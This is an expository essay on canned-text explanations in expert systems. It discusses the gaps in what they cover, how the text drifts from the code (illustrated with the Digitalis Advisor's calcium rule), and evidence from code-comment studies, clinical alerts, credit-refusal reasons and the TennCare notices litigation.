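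Gilbert (1989) argues in *Explanation and dialogue* that, outside special settings such as examinations and court cases, people seem to want an explanation only when something surprises them. Users of an advisory system typically try to make sense of the advice on their own first, and ask for help if that fails. Their questions therefore depend partly on what they already believe, which the person writing the text can only guess.

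### Questions of a new kind

If the builder knows the form of a question in advance, one template can answer many cases of it. *Explaining reasoning*, a survey of the field by Southwick (1991), describes MYCIN's later question-answering program, which used such templates extensively. Users could type questions such as "Did you consider that X is a compromised host?" or "Why didn't you use rule 189 for Org-1?" (an organism in the case). The program reduced each question to a set of keywords and classified it by type. A routine for that type then looked up the facts in the trace or the rules and filled in an answer template. The same routine could handle any organism or rule, so a handful of question types gave the program a very large number of answers.

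An expert system cannot answer a type of question that its builder left out, and adding one may take more than new wording. Southwick also describes Joe, a system by Wick and Slagle that borrowed the journalist's questions of who, what, where, when, why and how. To answer "who", Joe had to record who made each data entry, and to answer "when", it had to put a time stamp on each value. If a program has not stored who entered a potassium level, it cannot fill in that person's name in a template. The builder has to foresee the question before the consultation so that the program saves the facts needed to answer it.

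Gilbert tried to cover the whole range by classifying answers instead of questions, since the same question can call for different answers. His table groups 20 types of answer by the knowledge they draw on. Typical advisory systems could give two of them, which he calls classification and prescription, and MYCIN's "how" and "why" commands provided two more. Systems usually did not support the other 16, because the necessary knowledge was either missing or buried in the code. One of these is definition, which the user with the question about "stable" kidneys needed.

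Questions about what a program did not do are particularly hard to prepare for. A doctor using the toy program might ask why it didn't stop the digitalis altogether. The program has no step that stops the drug, so it has no sentence attached to such a step. A trace may not help either, because it normally leaves out the rules the program tried without success. Gilbert points out that more complete records would not solve the problem. A conclusion the program reached usually has one explanation, the steps that led to it. But there are indefinitely many reasons why it didn't reach some other conclusion, and most would seem irrelevant to the user. To store the relevant reason in advance, a writer has to think of both the missing action and the user who would expect it.

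Programs that generate their explanations have a version of this problem too. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, argue that such a program should compose its text from the knowledge it uses to solve problems, rather than use canned text or templates. But they accept that designers will fail to foresee some types of question, so they require that a builder be able to add new types easily. XPLAIN does not explain what "stable" means, which is an instance of the same limitation. Once a builder has added a method for answering requests for definitions, for example, a generator can apply it to every term in the knowledge base, whereas canned text needs a new sentence for each term.

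### Follow-up questions

Even a complete list of users' first questions would leave out the follow-up questions that answers prompt. Moore and Paris cite Moore's analyses of real advisory conversations, which found that people often do not understand the explanations they get and frequently ask about them. They give no rate, but a transcript in a later article shows how these questions arise.

*Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) includes a transcript in which a student asks a teacher for help writing a calculator program for an assignment. The program must store numbers in one list and operators, such as plus and minus, in another, but the student doesn't know how to store the operators. The teacher suggests storing them as characters or as code numbers, with 1 for plus and 2 for minus. The student asks whether plus and minus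 aren't both 1. He has confused the codes with the operators' precedence, a separate number that determines which operation the calculator performs first and is 1 for both. The teacher explains the difference, and the student says only "Oh... uh... uh...". The teacher then suggests a different way to do it.

The student could not have asked about the clash between the two sets of numbers until the teacher's answer introduced the codes. Someone writing that answer in advance would have to notice that it was likely to cause this confusion. The student's response, "Oh... uh... uh...", also could not be looked up in a list of questions, so the teacher had to guess from the conversation what had gone wrong.

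If the doctor reads that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous and types "why?" again, the toy program just repeats that sentence. The doctor might want to know how calcium has this effect, or why the program is checking for it in this patient. Moore and Paris point out that "Why?" means different things in different contexts. In their system, a text planner records the purpose of each part of an answer, and the system uses this record to interpret the next question.

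A programmer could store second and third layers of answers for the toy program. If each answer prompts three likely follow-ups, these two layers require 12 extra answers for every original one, and a fourth layer would bring that to 39. The real number would be smaller, because one definition of automaticity can be reused wherever the word appears. But to write each layer, the programmer has to guess how readers will misunderstand the one before it.

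Follow-up questions also affect how the first answer should be written. Gilbert describes how speakers commonly save time for both people by assuming that the listener already knows whatever is needed and relying on the listener to ask if not. He sees an explanation as something two people work out together in conversation. In the abstract of *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) likewise treat the user's feedback as something the system has to respond to. The author of a canned answer can't count on a chance to clarify, so they have to guess how much to explain. The same text may be tedious for a cardiologist and still too hard for a student to follow.

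### What the program knows about its own text

Swartout also objected that a program has no model of its own text, since to the computer "one text string looks much like any other". If a programmer accidentally swapped the first two strings in the toy program, it would still compute the same doses. But a doctor who typed "why?" during the calcium check on the seventy-year-old woman would read that the patient was too young to be treated.

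Swartout himself was concerned with more advanced explanations, such as analogies and accounts at different levels of abstraction. For example, high calcium and low potassium both increase automaticity, so a doctor who has just read about potassium needs only a short explanation of calcium that refers to the earlier one. XPLAIN could produce such an explanation. A writer could add "as with low potassium" to the toy program's sentence about calcium, but a doctor who asked about calcium first would see a reference to an explanation that had not yet appeared. To avoid this, the program would have to keep track of which sentences it had displayed and choose between two versions of the calcium sentence.

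*Pointing* (Moore and Swartout, 1990) describes an interface that depends even more heavily on such a model. The user points to the unclear part of an explanation, so the program does not have to work out what a typed question refers to. This works only if the system has some representation of what that part of the text is about, and a fixed string provides only the characters.

Builders can make up for some of this with labels. They can store a short and a long version of each explanation, as the translation system JEMAH did. They can also mark the calcium and potassium sentences as both being about automaticity, so that the program can refer from one to the other, or attach a definition to a difficult word for the reader to select. The complexity scores in Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype served a similar purpose for its concepts and rules. The objection is therefore strongest against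 unlabeled strings. But as the labels become more detailed, they turn into a partial model of the subject that someone must keep consistent with the sentences, and canned text loses much of its ease.

### How much coverage a system needs

One reply to the coverage objection is that users rarely ask computers for explanations. Gilbert found that studies disagreed on this. Explanation is common throughout conversations between people, but requests for it in sessions with computers seemed to be "few and far between". A builder might conclude that a small set of answers is enough.

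Gilbert gives other possible reasons for the low demand. Computers have no reputation for explaining themselves well, so people may not bother to ask. Talking to a machine is an odd social situation in which people tend to give commands. And most systems of the time could not give explanations that users would find helpful. In one experiment, requests were rare even when a person was secretly playing the part of the computer, so the limits of real software can't be the whole explanation. Users' expectations must have mattered too, and those could change if systems became better at answering. So if users of a poor system make few requests, that is weak evidence that they have few questions.

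Builders can also log the questions users ask and write answers to the common ones, rather than try to foresee everything. If a few questions account for most requests, this gives high coverage for little work. The procedure is sensible, and Swartout's trials were a small example of it. But a log from a program that accepts only "why?" will contain only "why?", whatever the doctors wanted to know. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Cases beyond the program's competence are unusual, so the questions they raise will probably be rare in the log. A system could therefore answer 95 percent of questions and still fail mainly on the patients for whom its advice was wrong.

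A builder who has no logs yet can start from a catalogue of questions, such as Gilbert's table. Liao, Gruen and Miller published a more recent one in *Questioning the AI* (2020). It lists typical questions that users might ask about an AI system, including why it gave a result, why it didn't give another one, and what would happen if the input changed. They used it in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners. A catalogue makes a builder less likely to overlook a whole type of question, but it can't supply the answers, and it would not have revealed that "stable" was ambiguous to a doctor thinking about one patient's kidneys.

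The coverage objection is weak against a small program that makes one sort of decision for users with similar training. The system that ranked treatments for herpes of the eye came close to this. With templates, a builder can also cover a program with many more possible cases, as long as users keep asking the same types of question. The objection is much stronger against a system like MYCIN, which has hundreds of rules and whose users might be students or specialists, especially if they expect a conversation. The program's behavior when it has no suitable answer also matters. The toy program displays a sentence every time the doctor types "why?", so nothing on the screen shows that the doctor may have been asking something else.

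## How stored explanations stop matching the program

An answer can fit the doctor's question and still be out of date. Swartout first raised this problem about documentation in general, in an earlier thesis, *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (1977). He argued that programmers tend to write documentation as an afterthought, so it reflects a change to the system only if the programmer bothers to update it. He also complained that documentation was often kept somewhere else and was missing when a user wanted it. Canned text solves only the second problem, because it appears on the screen at the right moment but someone still has to update it.

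The version of the Digitalis Advisor in that thesis used some canned text itself. In one session, the program asks whether the patient's ventricular rhythm has become regular, and the user types "why?". The program first states its current goals, which it translates from its own code. It then displays a prepared passage about patients with atrial fibrillation, a disordered rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart. If the lower chambers start to beat regularly in such a patient, they may no longer be following the upper ones, possibly because of digitalis poisoning. If a programmer had reorganized this part of the program, the statement of goals would have changed with the code, but the passage would have stayed the same until someone rewrote it.

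### What consistency means

A sentence in a stored explanation is consistent with a given version of the program if its claim about the program is true in every case where that version can display the sentence.

Under this definition, a sentence can be consistent with one version of a program and inconsistent with the next. This can happen because the program starts to behave differently in the cases where it has always displayed the sentence, or because it starts to display the sentence in new cases, where the claim was never true. Drift is this loss of consistency over time.

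Writers can make a stored explanation less likely to become false by leaving out details, but the reader then learns less. The toy program's explanation that it is checking calcium "because high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous" would stay true after almost any change to the numbers in the calcium test. A sentence that gives the threshold and the size of the reduction is more useful to a doctor who wants to check the dose, but a change to either number can make it false.

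The definition also covers justifications. Each one implies that a fact about the field makes the program's step reasonable, which is a claim about the program. A medical discovery can therefore make a justification inconsistent even if no one edits the program or the stored text.

### The calcium rule in two versions

Swartout's papers contain two versions of the same check. The old Digitalis Advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 if serum calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving intravenous calcium. The version XPLAIN generated uses a threshold of 11 and a multiplier of 0.8. In a run of this version that Swartout prints, the program lowers the dose from 0.25 to 0.20 for a patient with a calcium level of 13.

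Suppose, as an invented example, that the old program had stored the sentence "The program cuts the dose by a quarter when calcium exceeds 10", and the builders of the new program had kept it. The table gives the results for a patient with a starting dose of 0.25 and no other reason for a reduction.

| Serum calcium | Dose a reader of the sentence would expect | Dose from the old Advisor | Dose from the XPLAIN version |
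|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.20 |

At a calcium level of 13, the new program still reduces the dose, but by a fifth instead of a quarter. At 10.5, it does not reduce the dose. The toy program's seventy-year-old patient, whose calcium is exactly 11, would also keep her full dose, because the new test requires a level greater than 11. At 9, the sentence matches what both programs do, so a tester who tried only patients with normal calcium would find nothing wrong.

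The sentence was also incomplete under the old program, which would have made the same reduction for a patient with a calcium level of 9.5 who was receiving calcium through a vein. It was still consistent with the program, because "when" does not rule out other reasons for a reduction. With "only when", it would have been false from the start. Many readers would assume the "only" anyway, so a consistent sentence can still mislead them.

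### How text and program come apart

Some sentences are false from the time they are written. For example, a figure in Swartout's 1983 article shows the old Advisor asking for the level of serum calcium. The user types "why?" and the program correctly replies that it is checking sensitivity due to calcium. But a note to the reader between the question and the reply, written by a person, says the user wants to know why the program needs the level of serum *potassium*. Readers can find this mistake by comparing the note with the lines around it.

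An error that the text and the code share is much harder to find, because comparing the two does not reveal it. The old Advisor's code and explanations both treated myxedema, a thyroid condition, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. While building XPLAIN, Swartout found that myxedema did not combine with the other sensitivities as his method for joining the checks required. He went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. It therefore belonged in the part of the program that modeled excretion.

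The calcium example shows the most familiar kind of drift, in which a programmer changes the code but not the text. Comparing the two would reveal the mismatch, since the sentence has "10" and "a quarter" where the code uses 11 and 0.8.

People can also edit the text without changing the code. A copy editor might change "exceeds 10" to "is 10 or more" because it reads better, which makes the sentence false for a patient whose level is exactly 10. A cardiologist who learns of a better threshold might correct the sentence, assuming that the program takes its threshold from there. Comparing the text with the code would reveal both discrepancies, but not which version is right. Sometimes the text is right and the code is wrong. If a programmer mistypes a threshold of 11 as 1.1, a stored sentence with the correct number gives a reviewer a second record of what the builders intended, while a paraphrase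 of the code would repeat the 1.1.

A change elsewhere in the program can make a sentence false even if nobody edits the sentence or the step it describes. Swartout considers two policies for patients who have both high calcium and low potassium. The program could reduce the dose once for each condition, or only once when both are present. XPLAIN used the first policy, which was set outside the individual checks. Suppose the multiplier for low potassium is 0.8, the same as for high calcium. A patient with both conditions and a starting dose of 0.25 then gets 0.16 under the first policy and 0.20 under the second. The sentence "High calcium lowers this patient's dose by a fifth" is true under the first policy but false under the second, because the low potassium alone would have lowered the dose to 0.20. The calcium check is the same under both policies, so a reviewer would have to compare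 the sentence with the whole program to notice the problem.

A step may also start to run in cases its author did not foresee. The toy program displays "The patient is too young to be treated by this program" if the age is below 18. Suppose the data-entry screen initially requires an age, but a later version accepts a blank and stores it as 0. If a doctor then leaves the age blank for a seventy-year-old man, the program will display this message. The message still matches the test beside it, because 0 is less than 18, so a reviewer would find the error only by checking which patients can reach that step.

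Finally, medical knowledge can change while the code and the text stay the same. Suppose the old Advisor had stored the sentence "A calcium level above 10 calls for less digitalis", and cardiologists later agreed that the danger begins at 11. The code and the sentence would both still use 10. Comparing them would not reveal that both were out of date, so someone who follows cardiology would have to notice. Text that a program generates from its own stored knowledge can become outdated in the same way.

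### How errors accumulate

In a simple model, the risk of a stale explanation grows with each edit. Suppose each edit independently has a probability *p* of leaving at least one sentence stale, and nobody ever repairs one. After *n* edits, the probability that at least one sentence is stale is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05, this probability passes 50 percent at the fourteenth edit and reaches about 87 percent at the fortieth.

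Forty edits is not many for a system under development. MYCIN gained almost 300 rules between 1975 and 1978. The 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If programmers left a stale sentence behind once in 100 edits, the probability of at least one stale sentence after 40 edits would be about 33 percent. To keep it below 10 percent, they would have to make this mistake at most about once in 380 edits.

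The assumption that nobody repairs the text is probably too pessimistic for a well-run project. If someone reread every sentence after every ten edits and corrected all the errors, the probability would rise to about 40 percent just before each review and then fall back to zero. But a reviewer who compares each sentence only with its own step will miss errors caused by changes elsewhere in the program.

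The edits may not be independent either. Half of all programmers might never leave a stale sentence, while the other half do so in one edit out of ten. If a single programmer makes all 40 edits to a program, the average rate is still 0.05, but the probability of at least one stale sentence is now about 49 percent, because half of the programs stay accurate.

The risk also depends on the type of edit. Rewriting a calculation to run faster should leave every explanation true, while changing a threshold can make any sentence that mentions it false. In *An Empirical Study of Program Modification Histories*, Zelinka (1983), working at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, classified types of change using the records that programmers had kept of every change to several large programs. She also discussed using the classification in an interactive tool for updating user documentation. Such a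 tool could help lower *p* if it warned programmers about the changes most likely to make an explanation false.

Most of the sentences may still be accurate even when at least one is very likely to be stale. In the original model, an average of 2 of the 40 edits (40 × 0.05) leave a stale sentence behind. If this makes two of a system's 100 sentences false, a doctor who reads five different sentences, chosen at random, during a session has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a false one. The real figure would depend on which sentences were false, because doctors might see the calcium explanation every day and an explanation about a rare condition once a year.

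### "Difficult" or "impossible"

Researchers have stated this objection to canned text with varying strength. In his 1981 conference paper, Swartout wrote that separate editing makes it "difficult to guarantee consistency". In the 1983 article, he changed "guarantee" to "maintain". Moore and Paris went further in 1991, rejecting canned text and templates and arguing that, as a system evolves, it is "impossible to ensure" that the text accurately reflects what the program does.

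The stronger claim is false of some sentences, because a builder can test them. The invented calcium sentence makes a definite prediction about every patient who has no other reason for a reduction. A programmer could turn it into a test that runs before each release:

```
for calcium from 8.0 to 16.0 in steps of 0.1:
    if calcium > 10 then expected := 0.25 * 0.75
    else expected := 0.25
    if the program's dose differs from expected:
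        block the release and report the calcium sentence
```

The old Advisor would pass the test at all 81 calcium levels. The XPLAIN version would fail at 60: the ten from 10.1 to 11.0, where it makes no reduction, and the 50 above 11.0, where it reduces the dose by a fifth. The test would reveal the stale sentence before any doctor saw it.

Templates are another counterexample. When a template fills in a number from the same variable the calculation uses, that number cannot become outdated, although the words around it still can.

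Tests answer only part of the objection. They cannot check a justification, such as the claim that high calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. A sentence such as "I am adjusting the usual dose to suit this patient" must be more precise before anyone can decide what would count as a failure. A test also covers only the cases written into it. The test above includes no patients with low potassium, so it would not detect a change in how the program combines reductions.

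The test is also written by hand. If an editor changes "a quarter" to "a third" in the sentence but does not update the test, the program will still pass, and the sentence will be false. A builder can prevent this by generating the sentence from the test, but the result is no longer canned text in the original sense.

Rice's theorem also seems to support the word "impossible", but it applies only to general procedures. No general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no checker could verify every explanation of every program. A person can still verify a particular sentence about a particular program, and the calcium check is short enough to verify by reading it.

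The claim is more reasonable for the kind of system Moore and Paris were building, a framework that other people would use to construct expert systems in fields such as medicine and computer networks. The designers of a framework cannot test sentences that its users have yet to write, or make those users update the text after every edit, but they can build in a generator that reads the current knowledge base. A team writing a single hospital program has more control over its text and can do more to keep it accurate.

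Swartout's word "difficult" describes canned text in general better. If "ensure" means ruling out every possible mismatch, generated text can also fall short of that standard. For example, MYCIN's paraphrases used the fixed word "is" for a test whose threshold a programmer could change.

### When a false explanation is worse than none

Swartout noted in his doctoral thesis that accurate explanations let users assure themselves that a program is doing reasonable things. A false explanation can give them the same assurance when the program is not doing what they think.

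A cardiologist might believe that her patient's calcium level of 10.5 calls for a quarter less digitalis. The XPLAIN version makes no reduction and recommends 0.25. If it gives no explanation, she cannot tell whether it has allowed for the calcium, so she has a reason to check. If it displays the stale sentence, she will probably conclude that 0.25 is already the reduced dose and accept it. Her patient then gets a third more than the 0.1875 she would have chosen, which matters because the drug's poisonous dose is only about twice the helpful one.

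The stored sentence does harm even if the cardiologist is wrong about the threshold and 0.25 is the right dose, because it hides the fact that the program's threshold differs from hers. A sentence that correctly gave the program's threshold as 11 would have shown her the difference and let her decide.

The outdated sentence could also lead her to reject good advice. For a patient with a calcium level of 13 and a usual dose of 0.25, she would calculate 0.1875 and see that the program recommends 0.20. She might reasonably suspect an error in the program's calculation, even though only the explanation is wrong.

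How much harm a false explanation does depends on what the doctor would have done without it. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and checking a wrong one always reveals the error. A doctor who gets no explanations and checks half of the recommendations at random finds five of the ten errors on average. If a reassuring but false sentence accompanies all 100 recommendations and she checks only ten, she finds one error on average and misses nine. She makes 40 fewer checks, but the sentence does not help her choose which recommendations to check, because it appears with both right and wrong ones. If she would not have checked any of them anyway, the sentence does not cause her to miss any more errors.

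In some cases a stale sentence is better than no explanation. The invented sentence would remind a junior doctor who had forgotten about calcium that it affects the dose, which is true in both versions of the program. That reminder could help more than the wrong threshold harms. Moore and Paris state that users will trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, but they did not test this by giving people false explanations. People may trust a false explanation until they have a reason to doubt it.

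A doctor who catches a false explanation can't tell by looking which of the others are true, because canned text looks the same whether someone checked it last week or wrote it for an older version of the program. She may start to ignore all of the program's explanations, including true ones that would have warned her about a bad dose.

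## Evidence from code comments, clinical alerts and decision notices

Swartout, and later Moore and Paris, argued that canned text drifts because of how people build programs, but they did not count how many explanations in a working expert system had stopped being true. Without that count, the simple model of drift depends on a guess at *p*, the chance that an edit leaves a stale sentence behind.

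Better evidence comes from other settings where people keep text alongside the logic it explains. Programmers comment their code, hospitals attach messages to the rules that warn doctors, and lenders and public agencies send letters with stored reasons for turning people down. Some readers of these texts can check what they are told much more easily than others, so the figures do not carry over directly to expert systems.

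### Whether comments change when code does

A comment is a note in a program's source code that the computer ignores. People write both comments and canned text by hand. A programmer who doubts a comment can check it by reading the code on the next line, but a doctor using the toy program could not check its sentence about calcium this way.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) summarizes an earlier study in which Fluri and colleagues (2007) followed the histories of three open-source programs. Code changes accounted for 23, 52 and 43 percent of the comment changes in the three programs. In 97 percent of those cases, the programmer changed the comment in the same revision as the code. The 97 percent figure excludes comments that programmers should have changed but never did.

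Wen and colleagues measured how often comments change when code does. They extracted about 1.3 billion small changes from more than 3.3 million revisions of 1,500 popular Java projects on GitHub, each with at least 500 recorded revisions. They then checked whether a change to a method (a named block of code that does one job) came with a change to the comments in that method, or to the main comment on the class, the larger unit that contains it. Method comments changed in 7 percent of cases and class comments in 13 percent. Some code changes may have come with both, so between 13 and 20 percent came with at least one comment change.

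They present this as confirming the earlier study, but the two sets of percentages measure different things. Suppose programmers make 1,000 code changes, 50 of which come with a comment change, and also edit 50 comments for unrelated reasons. Half of all comment changes then come from code changes, but only 5 percent of code changes come with a comment change, and the second figure is the one needed to judge the risk of stale text.

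How often developers updated comments depended greatly on the type of change. When they changed a constructor, the code that sets up a new object, they also changed the class comment 83 percent of the time. When they changed a literal, a fixed value written into the code such as the 10 in the calcium test, they changed a comment in the method only 3 percent of the time and the class comment 4 percent of the time.

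Wen and colleagues counted how often the text could have gone stale, so these low percentages are not rates of drift and cannot supply a value for *p*. Many code changes leave the comments true, and Wen and colleagues point out that leaving a comment alone is not in itself bad practice. The projects were also among the most popular on GitHub, and many people read their code. A small team's medical program might get less attention.

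### Stale comments that somebody repaired

To find out what goes wrong, Wen and colleagues searched the same projects for revisions whose descriptions mentioned updated or outdated comments. They found 3,641 and examined 500 chosen at random. Two researchers classified each revision separately. They disagreed on 51 percent, so a third researcher settled many of the cases. Of the 500 revisions, 362 were real changes to comments.

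The largest group, with 136 revisions, dealt with what the program does. Developers corrected a wrong description in 35 of these, updated a comment to match new logic in 25, and only added detail in another 53. The researchers could not tell whether the 35 wrong descriptions had been false from the start or had become false later. The sample also leaves out every stale comment that nobody noticed, so it shows what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

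Several of the repairs fixed kinds of drift that can also affect canned explanations. In one project, a developer renamed a variable from "mIn" to "mStream" but left the old name in a comment, where it stayed for 20 days. In another, a developer corrected a misspelled setting that had stopped connection timeouts from working, but an example in a comment still contained the misspelling, so anyone who copied it would have reintroduced the fault. In a third, the code already supported a new version of the Tomcat web server, but a comment about that support became obsolete because of an outside event, the version's official release.

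Some errors lasted much longer. Developers of one Android project turned a class into a different kind of structure in 2012 but didn't correct its description until 2013. The Apache Groovy project changed its license in 2007, but one file carried the old license notice until 2011. Lawyers care about license notices, but this error presumably lasted because it had no effect on how the program ran.

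Stale comments can cause harm even when readers are able to check them. *On the Relationship between Comment Update Practices and Software Bugs*, by Ibrahim, Bettenburg and colleagues (2012), cites a manual analysis of bug reports for the FreeBSD operating system that traced sixty bugs to out-of-date comments. According to Wen and colleagues, Ibrahim's group also found that unusual lapses in updating comments were associated with a higher probability of new bugs. That result is weaker evidence of harm than the analysis of individual FreeBSD bugs, because programmers in a hurry may both neglect the comments and make more mistakes in the code.

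If comments can mislead programmers who have the code in front of them, doctors who see only the explanation have less protection. But thousands of doctors might read one canned sentence, while few people may ever look at an obscure comment. An error is more likely to be found when more people read it, provided that some of them already know the right answer and report it.

### How well software finds mismatches

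Checking every comment by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools to do it. A tool's precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall is the share of the real mismatches that it reports.

Some tools check only a few kinds of sentence whose meaning is easy to determine, such as a statement that a function will fail if it receives an empty value. *DocPrism* (2025), which describes a newer and more general detector, reports that earlier tools of this kind had a precision of 0.61 on a set of C and C++ programs and 0.48 on a set of Java programs. About half of the warnings in the Java set were therefore false, even though the tool checked only the easier sentences.

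Other tools use machine learning to look for mismatches of any kind. *CASCADE* (2026), which introduces a method that compares documentation with code by generating tests, evaluates an older learned tool called DocChecker. DocChecker had the highest recall of the tools compared but a precision of only 0.53. General-purpose language models had higher precision without special training, but their answers depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether there was an inconsistency, rather than whether the code and documentation were consistent, a model gave warnings that were more often correct but missed more mismatches.

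Precision also depends on how common mismatches are. Suppose a tool finds 80 percent of stale sentences and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. In a test set with 500 stale and 500 good sentences, it gives 450 warnings, of which 400 (89 percent) are correct. In a real system with 50 stale sentences out of 1,000, the same tool gives 135 warnings, of which only 40 (30 percent) are correct. *CASCADE* acknowledges that a reliable estimate of how common mismatches are would take either an enormous manual inspection or a detector accurate enough to replace one.

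Even 30 percent could be good enough for a hospital. A reviewer who read only the 135 flagged sentences, instead of all 1,000, would find 40 of the 50 errors. The other ten would remain, though, and people might not look for them because the tool had not flagged those sentences.

In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), a trained classifier flagged 15.05 percent of a large set of human-written comments as inconsistent with their code. It flagged at most 4 percent of the comments written by each of six language models, and only 0.52 percent of those by GPT-4-Turbo. The paper suggests that programmers often fail to maintain comments alongside the code.

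The 15 percent figure could easily be too high or too low. If the classifier missed nothing but wrongly flagged one in ten of the good human comments, the true share would be under 6 percent. The low figures for the language models suggest a lower false-alarm rate than that, but people write comments in a more clipped and varied style, which the classifier may classify less accurately. The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because the models had just written their comments from the code, so those comments had no time to become outdated.

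### Alerts whose logic failed

Clinical decision support is software that advises doctors and nurses as they use a patient's electronic record. Many systems display interruptive alerts, which are messages that stop the user's work when a condition holds. Like the toy program's age check, such an alert consists of a test and a stored sentence.

*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support, quotes the conclusion of a 2016 study by Wright and others that malfunctions in these systems are "widespread" and that existing testing and monitoring are inadequate to detect them before they reach users. However, a malfunctioning alert does not necessarily mean that its explanation no longer matches the program.

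Suppose a hospital has an alert for patients on digitalis with a calcium level above 10. If the laboratory starts sending calcium results under a new code, the alert may stop appearing because its logic has failed, even though its message still describes the rule correctly. If the hospital instead raises the threshold to 11 but leaves "above 10" in the message, the alert appears for the right patients, but its explanation no longer matches the rule.

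The published work on clinical alerts is mostly about their logic. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from various healthcare organizations, including alerts that appeared when they should not have and others that failed to appear when they should have. A common cause was that the rules counted medicines given by routes that do not carry the drug through the whole body, so an alert meant for tablets could respond to a skin cream.

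A fault like this can also make the wording wrong. If a patient uses only a cream for eczema and the alert displays "This patient is already taking a steroid", the message misleads the doctor even though no one has edited it. The toy program had the same problem when it treated a blank age as zero. The nine cases were collected as examples of malfunction, so they cannot show how often this happens. Sorting them by whether an alert appeared also does not show whether its message was true.

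*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* defines a malfunction as any undesired output of an alert during clinical work. This includes faulty logic, incorrect medical content, screen problems and conflicts between alerts. Changes in clinical recommendations, working routines, software releases and hospital policy can all contribute. The same changes make stored sentences outdated, but a count of malfunctions under this definition would not separate outdated text from other malfunctions.

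The clinical studies therefore do not measure how often explanations drift from the program, but they give reason to doubt that hospitals would notice drift by themselves. Hospitals have overlooked missing alerts, even though a missing alert can change what a doctor orders. A false reason given for correct advice is even harder to notice. Frequent alerts also tire the people who see them, and a doctor who dismisses a message without reading it will not report that its wording is out of date.

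### The checklist of reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have a legal duty to keep their explanations accurate. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must be able to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, and the lender ticks the ones that apply.

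A checklist is canned text from which a person or program chooses sentences, so it can fail when the real reason is not on the list. Under Regulation B, a lender whose actual reasons are not listed does not comply by ticking the closest one.

An invented case shows why the rule matters. A lender's scoring program turns down a woman mainly because her bank balance often falls close to zero just before payday. The nearest reason on the lender's form is insufficient income. If the lender ticks it, she may look for a better-paid job when she could have improved her chances by keeping a larger balance. She may also miss an error in the bank data because the letter led her to focus on her salary. The form could have been accurate for the lender's previous scoring method and become wrong when the new program replaced it.

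The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, addressed such programs in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the CFPB (2022) took the position that lenders must still give reasons when they use complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) turned to the checklist. It said that lenders using artificial intelligence or complex models may not rely on the sample reasons when those reasons do not accurately identify why they refused, as the rule about the closest reason already implied.

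The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with many other guidance documents issued since 2011, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. A circular sets out an agency's reading of the law, so withdrawing one does not by itself change the act or the regulation. Lenders no longer have an official statement of how the rule applies to complex models, but the withdrawal does not permit them to send inaccurate reasons.

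The circulars give no figures for how often lenders tick the wrong box, so they are no better than the clinical studies as a source for *p*. They are relevant to expert systems because they applied the standard that a stated reason must be the one actually used, not a sensible-sounding substitute from an approved list.

### Notices that misdescribed the decision

The closest modern counterpart to a canned-text expert system may be TEDS, a computer system that Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, began to use in 2019. TEDS applies rules to a person's records and can decide without human involvement whether that person qualifies for coverage. TennCare provides public health insurance to about 1.7 million people, including children in low-income families and adults with disabilities.

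TEDS also generates each notice of decision, using a series of if-then statements. When a condition holds, it adds a stored passage to a template. Every notice contained the sentence "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." Notices that denied coverage also included a statement that TennCare had checked the facts it had against its coverage groups.

People who had lost their coverage sued TennCare's director. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that these assurances were "untrue and inherently misleading". TEDS could not reliably evaluate some disability categories because it had not properly loaded the data showing who belonged in them.

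Michael Hill was one of the people affected. He qualified for coverage as a disabled adult child, a category for certain people who became disabled before age 22 and receive Social Security benefits through a parent. TennCare must ignore those benefits when it calculates their income. When TennCare moved his records into TEDS in January 2019, the system put him into another category, where it ignored much less of his income. It then found his income too high and began to end his coverage. His sister read in a later notice that TennCare had looked at him for different kinds of coverage, and believed it had considered the right category. TennCare restored him to that category in April 2020.

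TennCare's director argued that TEDS was designed to test every category, and that the mistakes came from bad data, workers' errors and other defects. If so, the sentence correctly described the process even when the process reached the wrong result. The court did not accept the distinction. The sentence was useful to Hill's sister only if TennCare had considered the category that applied to her brother, and she could not learn whether it had from a description of the intended design. The builders of an expert system could easily make the same mistake, since they write explanations from their knowledge of what the program is supposed to do.

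The court also found that TennCare knew about the defects and did not amend the sentence while it worked on them. The data problem for Hill's category lasted until April 2023. Removing the assurance would have made the notice true with much less effort than repairing the system, but TennCare would then have had to tell people that it might have overlooked a category in which they qualified.

Another stored passage failed because it was too general. Until December 2022, every notice that ended someone's coverage cited the same 95-page compendium of eligibility rules as its legal basis. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. Federal rules require the specific regulation that supports the decision. The official in charge of the system's design admitted that TennCare had known this but had put off the change because other work on the system seemed more urgent.

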